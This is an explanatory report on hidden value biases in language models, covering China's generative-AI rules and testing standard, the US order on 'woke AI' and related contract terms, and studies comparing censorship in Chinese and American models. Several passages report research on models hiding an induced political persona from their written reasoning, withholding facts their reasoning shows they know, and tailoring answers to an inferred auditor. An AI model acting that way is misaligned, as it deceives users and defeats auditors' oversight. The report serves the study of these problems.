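# Hidden value biases in language models: government content rules, commercial secrecy and the limits of auditing

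## How values get into a language model, and what makes a bias hidden

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every word or piece that could come next, picks one and adds it to the text. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model and which stay fixed while people use it. Chat products such as ChatGPT in the United States and DeepSeek in China give people access to a model of this kind through a website or an app, and people ask them about history, law, elections and wars.

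A value bias is a consistent tilt in a language model's answers towards certain people, institutions, or political or moral positions. Consistency matters because models usually pick their words partly at random, so one odd answer proves little. A value bias is hidden when nobody tells users about it and they cannot readily see it in a single answer.

A bias is always relative to some reference point. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Bias to Positionality* that a system that makes decisions can be judged against a law or a protected characteristic, but there is no such standard for a chatbot drafting an essay. They prefer to ask what position a model's output reflects. The word "bias" is still usable if whoever measures it names the comparison, which may be another model, the survey answers of some population, the same question in another language, or a matching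 question about another country.

### Five points of entry

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it taken from the web. The model tends to absorb whatever that collection favours or lacks. The people who assemble the collection also make choices, sometimes with unintended results. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite C4, a web collection whose makers tried to filter out harmful text but also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text. Governments can influence this stage without touching a model. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, note that decades of deletion have left Chinese-language collections with little about protests. *State media control influences large language models* reports that extra pretraining on state-coordinated media (news text that a state scripts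 or curates, whichever outlet prints it) made one model's answers about Chinese leaders and institutions more positive.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training shapes how it answers, first with example questions and answers, then usually with rewards or rankings that favour some answers over others. Someone has to decide what a good answer about abortion or Taiwan looks like, and training builds that judgement into the weights. The example answers seem to matter most. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced models through post-training and found that training on example answers sets a value profile that persists. Later ranking with widely used datasets changed little, because their preferred and rejected answers differ little in values. Ranking did override the earlier profile when the researchers built datasets in which those values differed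 widely.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a stack in which the model's developer writes one layer, a company that builds an app on the model adds another, and the user's message comes last, with the lowest priority. Most parties see only what they wrote themselves. The placement of a fact can also affect the output. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models the same demographic details, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message, and all six produced more biased descriptions of the groups when the details were in the system prompt.

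A filter is separate software that blocks or removes text before or after the model handles it. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) analyzed the network traffic of five Chinese chat services and found blocks on questions, answers and web searches.

Web search is the remaining way for values to enter a model's answers. Many products fetch pages and give them to the model along with the question. The answer can then reflect any slant or gaps in the search results, even if the model's weights have no such slant.

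### Why no model is free of values

A pretrained language model already reflects the norms and omissions of its data. Post-training then changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, so nobody can simply remove its effects. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) treats the idea of a neutral model with politics added later as a mistake.

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) draw on political philosophy to argue more broadly that a midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they also hold that neutrality comes in degrees and that a developer can get closer to it or further away, so complaints about bias are still meaningful even if every model is biased.

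Models can sensibly differ in which biases the developer discloses, who chose them, and whether a user has any chance of noticing them. Who chose a bias separates censorship from other tilts. Pan and Xu use "censorship" to mean content limits that a government mandates and companies carry out. Such a mandate is a state content requirement, a law, standard or contract term by which a government sets what a model must, may or must not say. China's 2023 rules for generative AI are one example. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more loosely. It applies "global censorship" to cases where all the major models refuse to help with weapons or hacking, and "local censorship" to cases where one model withholds what others answer, whether the policy came from a state or from the company. The narrower definition has the advantage of specifying who made the choice.

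Limits of either sort reach the user as refusal or reframing. In a refusal, the model declines to answer or gives no reply. In reframing, it answers, but with omissions, falsehoods or an official narrative in place of a factual account. Pan and Xu found three patterns among the wholly inaccurate answers they collected. Some disputed the question, as when a model replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Some left out the main point, such as an account of Chinese internet policy that didn't mention the Great Firewall, the country's system for blocking foreign sites. Others were invented, as when a model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu warn that invented answers can also come from sparse training data, since models make things up about obscure people too.

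Refusals are the easier form of bias to count, but counting only refusals can mislead. Naseh and colleagues gathered about 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model did not answer directly, although three other models raised no safety objection to them. R1 openly refused 2.7 per cent of the prompts and answered the other 97.3 per cent with a stock passage favourable to China.

### Three senses of "hidden"

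Some biases are hidden because the developer conceals their source. System prompts are the clearest case. Neumann and colleagues quote one that Microsoft suggests to customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, which tells the model to refuse requests for its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". A user therefore learns little by asking the model about its instructions. Companies also keep these texts private to protect trade secrets and make attacks harder, so concealment does not prove a political motive.

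Other biases are unknown even to the developer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, show how that could happen. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers, and built eleven training collections in which one group's answers made up 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent of the examples. They post-trained three models on these collections by five different routes. Their agreement score is

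$$\text{Agr}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model's answer matches the majority of group 1 and of group 2. A score of 0.5 means no preference. If post-training merely copied the mixture, a collection with 70 per cent of its answers from group 1 would give 0.7. The scores came out more lopsided than the data when the models answered directly, and the tilt carried over, more weakly, to questions that the training had not covered. When the models reasoned before answering, most of the exaggeration went away but the tilt stayed.

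Liu and colleagues then used the tilted models to generate training data for smaller ones. The smaller models acquired the preference even though the data contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer who searched that data for political content would have found nothing to remove. The set-up is artificial because the first models were trained only on multiple-choice opinions, so it demonstrates a mechanism but gives little indication of how large the effect would be in a commercial product. A related effect, "subliminal learning", is less well established. In it, a model trained on number sequences written by a model with a strong preference for cats sometimes acquires that preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

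In the third sense, a bias is hidden from a reader because no single answer shows it. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model that declines political requests from one side only. Each refusal looks like caution, and the preference shows only when the responses are viewed together. Conversely, a model that is neutral on average can produce a slanted reply by chance.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages and concluded that a single pass through the Political Compass Test, a popular quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis, is an unreliable measure of a model's position, because language, wording and answer format all changed the result. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) suggests that part of the left lean often reported in models may come from a model adapting its answers to the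 sort of person it infers is asking.

A model's written reasoning does not always reveal its biases. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes models that were told to hide the political character they were playing. The character influenced their decisions, but they never mentioned it in their reasoning. This behavior was induced, so it shows only that such concealment is possible.

People are bad at noticing bias in a model's suggestions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments, with 2,582 participants, in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted writers' attitudes in the direction of the bias. Most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence. The Transmitter reports that telling participants about the bias, whether before or after the task, made no difference. If that holds for chatbots generally, disclosure is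 worth having but will not by itself undo the effect.

### What an outsider can reach

A company can offer the same model in three forms. With open weights, anyone can download the model's learned numbers and run it on their own machine without the company's filters, but they usually can't see the training data. A programming interface, or API, lets other software send text to a model on the company's servers, and the caller can normally add a system prompt. The consumer chat product adds the company's own system prompt, filters and search tool. Pan and Xu, who tested through APIs, acknowledge that they could have missed what chat users encounter. In manual checks, they saw whole conversations shut down and deleted.

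An auditor with black-box access to a model can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor read and change the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Grey-box access falls between the two, but the term has no settled meaning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to system prompts, logs and stores of retrieved documents, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it for a partial view of the model's workings, such as its word probabilities. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses "outside-the-box" for access to documents, training data and internal test results.

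Outsiders mostly get black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that even this is at the developer's discretion. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports disagreement over whether black-box access is enough. Open weights help only partly, because they give outsiders white-box access to the model but no access to the filters of the chat service built on it.

### A refusal about Tiananmen Square

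Suppose a user asks a chat product about the 1989 Tiananmen protests in Beijing, which the Chinese army ended by force. The product apologizes and offers to discuss something else. Any of the five points of entry could have caused this response.

| Possible cause | What happened | What an observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The training text held too little about the protests for the model to give an account | The training data, or repeated failure to draw the facts out of the weights by other means |
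| Post-training | The model has the facts, but learned from examples or rewards to decline | Open weights run privately, ideally beside the version from before post-training |
| System prompt | The operator's instructions rule the subject out | The text of the prompt, or the same model with a different one |
| Filter | Other software stopped the question or replaced the answer | Server logs; failing those, error codes or a reply that appears and then vanishes |
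| Web search | The fetched pages left the protests out, or the search failed | The list of pages, and the same question with search switched off |

DeepSeek's R1 has open weights, so outsiders can run it themselves and narrow down the cause of its refusals. Naseh and colleagues found that the refusals persist when R1 runs locally. When they asked a local copy to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it skipped its usual reasoning and declined. A local copy has no company filter or search tool, and its user chooses the system prompt, so the cause of that refusal must lie in the weights.

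That leaves pretraining and post-training, and the question of whether the model knows the facts it withholds. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's visible reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics and found that sensitive terms in the reasoning were often missing from the answer. A model that knew nothing about a topic would be unlikely to use those terms in its reasoning. Lin describes two other kinds of project, in which outside groups altered R1 until it answered such questions. Some retrained it on factual answers, which is weak evidence because the retraining could have supplied the facts. Others removed or edited the weights most closely tied to censorship, and their results are harder to explain unless the model already had the knowledge. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) searches for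 such knowledge systematically, using 90 questions whose true answers the researchers know and a range of methods for getting models from the Chinese Qwen family to give those answers.

All this suggests that post-training causes R1's refusals when the model runs locally, but a refusal in the official app may have another cause. Lin reports that the app also has server-side filters, which interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects like this one. Both causes can operate at once, so removing only one would leave the user with much the same apology.

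Outside observers of a closed model have only indirect evidence of whether its weights or a separate filter produced a response. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3 Max, accessed through an API, returned bare server errors on sensitive prompts, which suggests that a filter blocked the questions before they reached the model. Repeating a prompt helps a little, because Ablove and colleagues found that blocks on questions recur almost every time, while blocks on answers are intermittent. A fluent apology could come from almost any part of the system, and Lin concludes that outsiders cannot separate the effects of a closed system's weights from those of its filter.

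Even a complete technical explanation of the refusal would not establish who wanted it. R1's weights look the same whether a regulator demanded the behaviour, the company guessed at what a regulator would demand, or the people who wrote the training examples followed their own habits. Pan and Xu say that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the differences they measured. Tests of the model cannot provide evidence of the cause, which lies in the rules themselves and in company records.

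## What governments require models to say or not to say

China and the United States both have written rules about political content in language models. China's rules apply to companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public, and list what the output must not contain. The American rules apply only to models that federal agencies buy, and a vendor can satisfy part of them by providing documents.

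### China's Interim Measures

Seven Chinese central government departments, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public there is exempt.

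Article 4 requires these services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", twelve values promoted by the Communist Party, including patriotism and harmony. It also bans content that other laws already prohibit, such as content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, incites separatism, undermines social stability, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, as well as "fake and harmful information". Many countries restrict some of this. The ban on harming the nation's image is much broader, because even an accurate account of a famine or a massacre can harm it. Article 4 also requires providers to make their output more accurate, but it doesn't specify what they should do when accuracy conflicts with that ban.

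Article 9 makes a provider legally responsible, as a producer of online content, for what its chatbot writes. If the provider discovers illegal output, Article 14 requires it to stop and remove the output, correct the model through further training, and report the matter to the authorities. The training requirement means that the rules affect a model's weights as well as the filters around it, which matters to anyone trying to trace a bias.

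Under Article 17, services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government. The phrase is broad enough to cover any general-purpose chatbot. Article 19 lets inspectors, who must keep commercial secrets confidential, demand an explanation of a model's training data, labelling rules and algorithms. A Chinese regulator can therefore learn a good deal about how a company shaped its model's answers without the company's users learning anything from the inspection.

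The government's stated aims, in Article 1, are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organizations. The final text is milder than a draft of April 2023. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, the draft would have required a government safety review of every model and allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The Interim Measures instead refer regulators to the penalties in existing laws. Where those laws provide none, regulators can issue warnings or order corrections, and can suspend a service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The internet regulator can also ask other bodies to take "technical measures" against services based abroad, which presumably means blocking them.

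### How a provider complies

Article 4 gives developers little to test against. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, supplied the detail in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) turned most of it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, with the same test sizes and pass marks. The government issued the standard on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. Its listed drafters include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

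Both texts are based on a list of 31 risks. Eight concern violations of socialist core values and largely repeat Article 4. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as breach of copyright, seven concern the rights of other people, and two concern the accuracy and usefulness of output in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard names each risk in a few words and leaves providers to write their own procedures for recognizing it. Two companies could therefore define "harming the national image" differently and both comply.

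Before collecting training data from a source, such as a web domain, a data supplier or a ready-made dataset, a provider checks a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning that it contains one of the first 29 risks, the provider must not collect from that source. The same limit applies to a second check after collection. If 6 of every 100 sampled pages on a foreign news site criticize Party rule in a way the provider counts as a risk, the provider must drop the whole site, including the pages with nothing objectionable in them. A provider that uses foreign data must combine them "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio. The TC260 document went further and barred the use of any information that China blocks under its internet laws.

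The provider then filters everything it has collected, using keywords, software classifiers and human checks, which can leave the model ignorant of banned subjects.

The keyword library must contain at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500 entries, so the provider chooses what the other 7,500 cover. The provider must update the library at least once a week. Providers use the same kind of list to screen training data, check answers and detect forbidden input from users.

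The provider must also train and examine the people who label data and write example answers. It must keep separate instructions for "functional" labelling, which improves the model's skills, and "safety" labelling, which makes its answers comply. Safety labelling is the most direct way the list of risks affects post-training, and at least one reviewer must approve every safety item.

For testing, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others. It also builds two banks of at least 500 questions each to test refusals. One contains questions the model must refuse, all tied to the political and discrimination risks. The other contains questions it must answer, on subjects that include China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", as well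 as gender, age, occupation and health. The provider updates the banks monthly.

The table sets the pass marks in the 2025 standard beside the results of an imaginary chatbot that handles only text.

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Imaginary result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of listed risks | 3,880 (97%) | Pass |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of listed risks | 98.6% | Pass |
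| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of listed risks | 930 (93%) | Pass |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of listed risks | 914 (91.4%) | Pass |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 291 (97%) | Pass |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 24 (8%) | Fail |

This chatbot fails the output safety part of the assessment, where a provider has to meet every threshold. It refused 24 of the 300 questions it is supposed to answer, and the limit is 15. Suppose the company retrains it to refuse less. It now refuses only 12 of those questions, but it also answers more of the forbidden ones. It refuses 282 of those 300, and the minimum is 285, so it fails again.

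A model that refuses 95 per cent of forbidden questions in the long run would, by chance, refuse fewer than 95 per cent in a random sample of 300 about four times in ten. With a long-run rate of 97 per cent, it would fall below 95 per cent about one time in fifty. A sensible company will therefore aim well above the required 95 per cent.

The two refusal tests together probably encourage reframing. To pass, a chatbot must answer many questions about China's political system and history without harming the national image, and the easiest way to do that is to give an official or incomplete account. The standard does not prescribe such an account, and the texts alone do not show whether companies respond this way.

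The standard also affects whether a bias sits in the weights or in a filter. It defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. A company whose raw model scores below the 90 per cent pass mark for answers therefore cannot pass just by filtering its output. It has to change the model, for example by the "safety fine-tuning" that the standard suggests. But a model can pass with up to one risky answer in ten, and a company that wants to stop those needs filters too. The standard separately requires software that detects forbidden input, and it tells providers to suspend service to users who keep entering it.

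A provider has to publish the limitations of its service, a summary of the models and algorithms it uses, and its rule on suspensions. It does not have to publish the keyword library, the question banks or a list of subjects the chatbot will not discuss.

### Filing and enforcement

The provider runs these tests itself or pays an outside tester to run them. Almost nobody hires an outside tester, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer of the 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The provider submits its labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions with its application.

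The 2024 document also calls for a full assessment report that marks each provision as met, not met or not applicable. If the provider did the assessment in-house, its legal representative must sign the report, along with the managers responsible for the overall assessment and for its legal part. Failing a provision does not automatically end the application. The provider explains the failure and how it plans to fix it, and the overall conclusion is that the requirements are "partially met".

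GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, so it is not legally binding in itself. In practice a company has little choice, because it needs the regulator's approval and the regulator runs its own tests. Bit Wise writes that officials get access to the model before launch and that meeting the standard is necessary but not sufficient. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, told its customers that provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration often demand higher scores than the standard requires. NetEase recommends 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent on forbidden questions.

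The rules on training data look weaker in practice. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements to trace data and respect copyright are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies can use forbidden data and conceal it. Officials can test a finished chatbot much more easily than they can search the trillions of words it was trained on. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, also doubted, in the introduction to its translation of the final standard, that China could enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

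Enforcement continues after launch. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration announced a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, part of its long-running "Clear and Bright" series. The campaign's targets included services that had skipped the filing.

Chinese companies have criticized the rules mainly for the burden they impose. In an April 2024 article quoted by Bit Wise, Alibaba asked for a more open attitude to training data in exchange for tighter control of output, which would let models learn more while still restricting what they tell users. Outside critics object to the rules' purpose. Bit Wise calls political censorship the bottom line of the standard, because the keyword library and the refusal tests cover only political content and discrimination, out of 31 risks. CSET likewise notes in *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, its translation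 of a companion draft on training data, that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

Besides censorship, the standard covers privacy, copyright, discrimination and child protection. Companies use the same tools for all of these, which makes auditing harder. A keyword list that blocks ethnic slurs can also block a dissident's name, and an outsider who sees a refusal cannot tell which part of the list caused it.

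### The American order and the budget office's memo

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that comply with two "Unbiased AI Principles".

Under the truth-seeking principle, a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the ideological neutrality principle, it should be a nonpartisan tool and should not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

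The order's rationale is that ideological aims make models less accurate. Its main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It also cites a model that would not "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes the order as protecting Americans from such output. But the order's requirements apply only to models that agencies buy, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

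The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, turned the principles into instructions on 11 December 2025. In memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the office's director, Vought (2025), required agencies to put the principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report output that breaks the principles. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the memo to them where they can. Models that an agency obtains free under an open-source licence are also exempt, but agencies should still check them before use. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

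Every vendor has to hand over its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, the system or the data (a "card", in the industry's term), and guides for users. It must also provide a way for users to complain about biased output. Large developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for an enhanced set of information, including:

- training steps that affect how factual the model's answers are;
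- system prompts, especially their instructions for questions where the evidence is incomplete or open to interpretation;
- the types of output that filters restrict;
- bias tests and their methods, such as pairs of matching prompts on political subjects;
- training that took place outside the United States, and where;
- changes that the developer made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government.

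The request about other governments' rules would require a vendor to disclose that it had adjusted a model to meet China's standard. Read literally, it also covers changes made for an American state. It is the item on the list that deals most directly with government content requirements, but it is optional, so an agency that asks only for the minimum may never learn of such changes. The minimum also doesn't require a vendor to provide the system prompt, which is often the most revealing document.

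### How far disclosure counts as compliance

The order instructs the budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. A company may therefore sell the government a model with a political judgment built into it if the company discloses that judgment.

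This route applies only to neutrality. If a vendor fully documents that it trained a model to follow Chinese rules, and the model describes the 1989 Tiananmen protests as a minor disturbance without deaths, the answer is still false, and the truth-seeking principle has no exception for falsehoods that the vendor discloses. It is less clear whether a model that openly declined to discuss the protests would violate the principle, which concerns how a model answers and does not expressly require it to answer everything.

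Disclosure also helps only with judgments that somebody knows about. The neutrality principle forbids developers from intentionally building bias into a model, but the experiments of Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can also become biased without its developer knowing. The developer could sell such a model without violating the principle, and even honest documentation would not mention the bias. An agency would have to test the model to find it.

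The order permits judgments that are readily accessible to the "end user", but under the memo, most of the documents go to the agency that signs the contract. When a government website has a chatbot, the end user is a member of the public. Vought suggests that agencies may need extra documentation for public-facing models, but he does not require them to publish it.

### What has gone into contracts

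The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026, five days before the deadline. The clause went well beyond the memo. According to a law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), it would ban AI components from non-American entities and let the government run automated tests for bias. An agency could suspend a model that failed to comply, and the contractor could have to pay for its removal.

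The draft would also have overridden vendors' own rules about what their models decline to do. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) quotes the provision, under which a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of a vendor's discretionary policies. The draft came amid a dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over limits on how the department could use them. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) reports that the administration had ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

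GSA then scaled back its proposal in stages. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, describe a second draft of 17 June that applied only to large language models and shifted the emphasis to protecting government data. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that still had major objections, including to the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source models.

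GSA issued the final clause around 1 October 2026 as a "deviation", which lets agencies depart from the normal purchasing rules before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause becomes mandatory on 19 October. It drops most of the language about unbiased AI, according to Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’*, but vendors must still supply documentation on request, and the government can still evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content". Some earlier critics were relieved, but commentators, including people from the digital rights groups Electronic Frontier Foundation and Center for Democracy and Technology, still had concerns.

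Almost seven months after the deadline, GSA's standard clause contains a weaker version of what the order called for. But the order and the memo remain in force, and an agency can write stricter terms into its own contracts.

### Is the American order a content requirement?

The order's text supports the charge that it is itself a content requirement, because it is a government instruction, applied through contract terms, about what a model must and must not write. Its treatment of ideology is also one-sided. Its definition of DEI includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, all of which scholars study and argue about, but the order gives no example of a dogma from the political right. A vendor would have good reason to worry about a model that describes systemic racism as real, and much less reason to worry about one that denies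 it.

Vought's memo softens the order's neutrality principle by leaving out the words "such as DEI", so that it covers dogmas of any kind. But the order's original wording is still in force, and a vendor has to guess which version an official will have in mind.

A vendor that misjudges these vague requirements could lose a lot of money. Vought tells agencies to treat the requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment. According to Mondaq's second analysis, this word could expose a vendor to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that bills it dishonestly. There is no agreed test for ideological neutrality, and Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible. A cautious company might therefore train its model to avoid whatever the current administration dislikes.

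In the order's defence, a government has to choose what it buys, and an agency has good reason to reject a tool that gives false answers. The disclosure route also leaves room for models with different values. A company that dislikes the terms can still sell the same model to everyone else, while a Chinese company that fails its filing cannot do so at home. The order is therefore less severe than China's rules, but it is still a content requirement, and its one-sided examples weaken its claim to neutrality.

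### Reach

Turkey and India have intervened case by case, without anything like China's pass marks. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on some content from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after it produced insults about President Erdoğan. On 1 March 2024 India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested models to the public. The ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later but kept an instruction that AI models should not threaten the integrity of elections.

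On paper, China's rules apply only in the mainland and the American rules only to federal contracts, but their effects can spread further through the models. A Chinese company that changes its weights to pass the tests at home may release the same weights worldwide, and anyone who downloads them gets the changes as well. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, still refuses some questions when people run it on their own machines abroad. No Chinese rule requires those refusals for users abroad, who get them because training a second model costs money.

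American terms could spread in the same way if a vendor trained one model for the government and everyone else. But one cheaper option is to give federal customers a different system prompt, and the memo's optional list includes customizable instructions of this kind. A federal employee and a private customer might then get different answers from the same weights, and neither would see why.

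## Comparing models built in China with models built elsewhere

If China's rules shape what models write, models built there should answer differently from models built elsewhere, especially on the subjects the rules cover. Pan and Xu, who study Chinese politics at Stanford and Princeton, tested both predictions in a February 2026 paper in *PNAS Nexus*. Later studies have used its design, and at least one has misquoted its results.

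### Pan and Xu's 145 questions

Pan and Xu drew their questions from three records of what the Chinese government suppresses. The first lists events that censors removed from social media, which Pan helped document in earlier research. The second is Human Rights Watch's reporting on China from 2015 to 2022. The third is a set of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. Using existing records left them less room to pick questions they already knew a model would fail.

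Pan and Xu classed 30 of the 145 questions as less sensitive. These cover subjects that people in China can discuss within limits, such as regulations, historical events and top leaders, and leave out dissidents and acts of repression. Pan and Xu chose them by judgement and then checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about each one.

The four Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all from 2023, and DeepSeek, from 2025. The five American ones were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and an "uncensored" version of it, all from 2023, and GPT-4o, from 2025. All nine received the questions in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and all except Ernie Bot also received them in English. Each model answered every question in 100 separate conversations, with the questions in a new random order each time, which gives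 14,500 answers per model in each language. Ernie Bot had fewer than 100 conversations at some settings.

To count refusals, Pan and Xu searched replies of up to 100 characters for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". This rule agreed with human and machine judgements more than 90 per cent of the time. They called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the key components of the correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, has to state that she is a journalist who was arrested. The accuracy scoring agreed with human judgements 83 per cent of the time.

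| Model, asked in Chinese | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek | About 36% | About 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | Between BaiChuan and DeepSeek |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8.3% |
| American models | 0 to 2.8% | 6 to 10% (GPT models only) |

The refusal rates separate the two groups cleanly, but they also vary greatly among the Chinese models. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, gives a range of 30 to 60 per cent for the Chinese models, excluding ChatGLM.

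Chinese models also gave shorter answers. BaiChuan's were the shortest, averaging 172 characters, Ernie Bot's were close to that, and GPT-4o's were the longest. The Chinese models' answers were still shorter on average after Pan and Xu removed refusals, which are short and could have caused the gap by themselves.

The accuracy results are less clear-cut. BaiChuan and ChatGLM fall within the range of the GPT models, but a model that refuses more often has fewer chances to be wrong. If the percentages are shares of all responses, as Pan and Xu's wording suggests, then about 21 per cent of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate, compared with about 9 per cent for ChatGLM and about 34 per cent for DeepSeek. In the inaccurate answers, the models disputed the question, left out the main point or invented facts.

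Models could also refuse questions on unexpected topics. DeepSeek declined to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

Pan owns shares in Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and Xu owns shares in Microsoft. They disclose this and state that it did not influence the work. They also published the prompts and data, so anyone can run the same test on newer models.

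### What the comparison can rule out

A plain gap between Chinese and American models could come from anything that differs between the two countries' AI industries. Pan and Xu therefore made a double comparison, of origin and of sensitivity. With $r$ for the rate of refusal, the logic is

$$D=(r_{\text{Chinese, sensitive}}-r_{\text{other, sensitive}})-(r_{\text{Chinese, mild}}-r_{\text{other, mild}})$$

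If Chinese models were only more reluctant in general, the gap would be the same on both kinds of question and $D$ would be zero. Pan and Xu plotted each model's refusal rate on all 145 questions against its rate on the 30 milder ones, but did not calculate $D$. They found that the Chinese models refused far less on the milder questions, and that the gap in answer length also disappeared on those questions.

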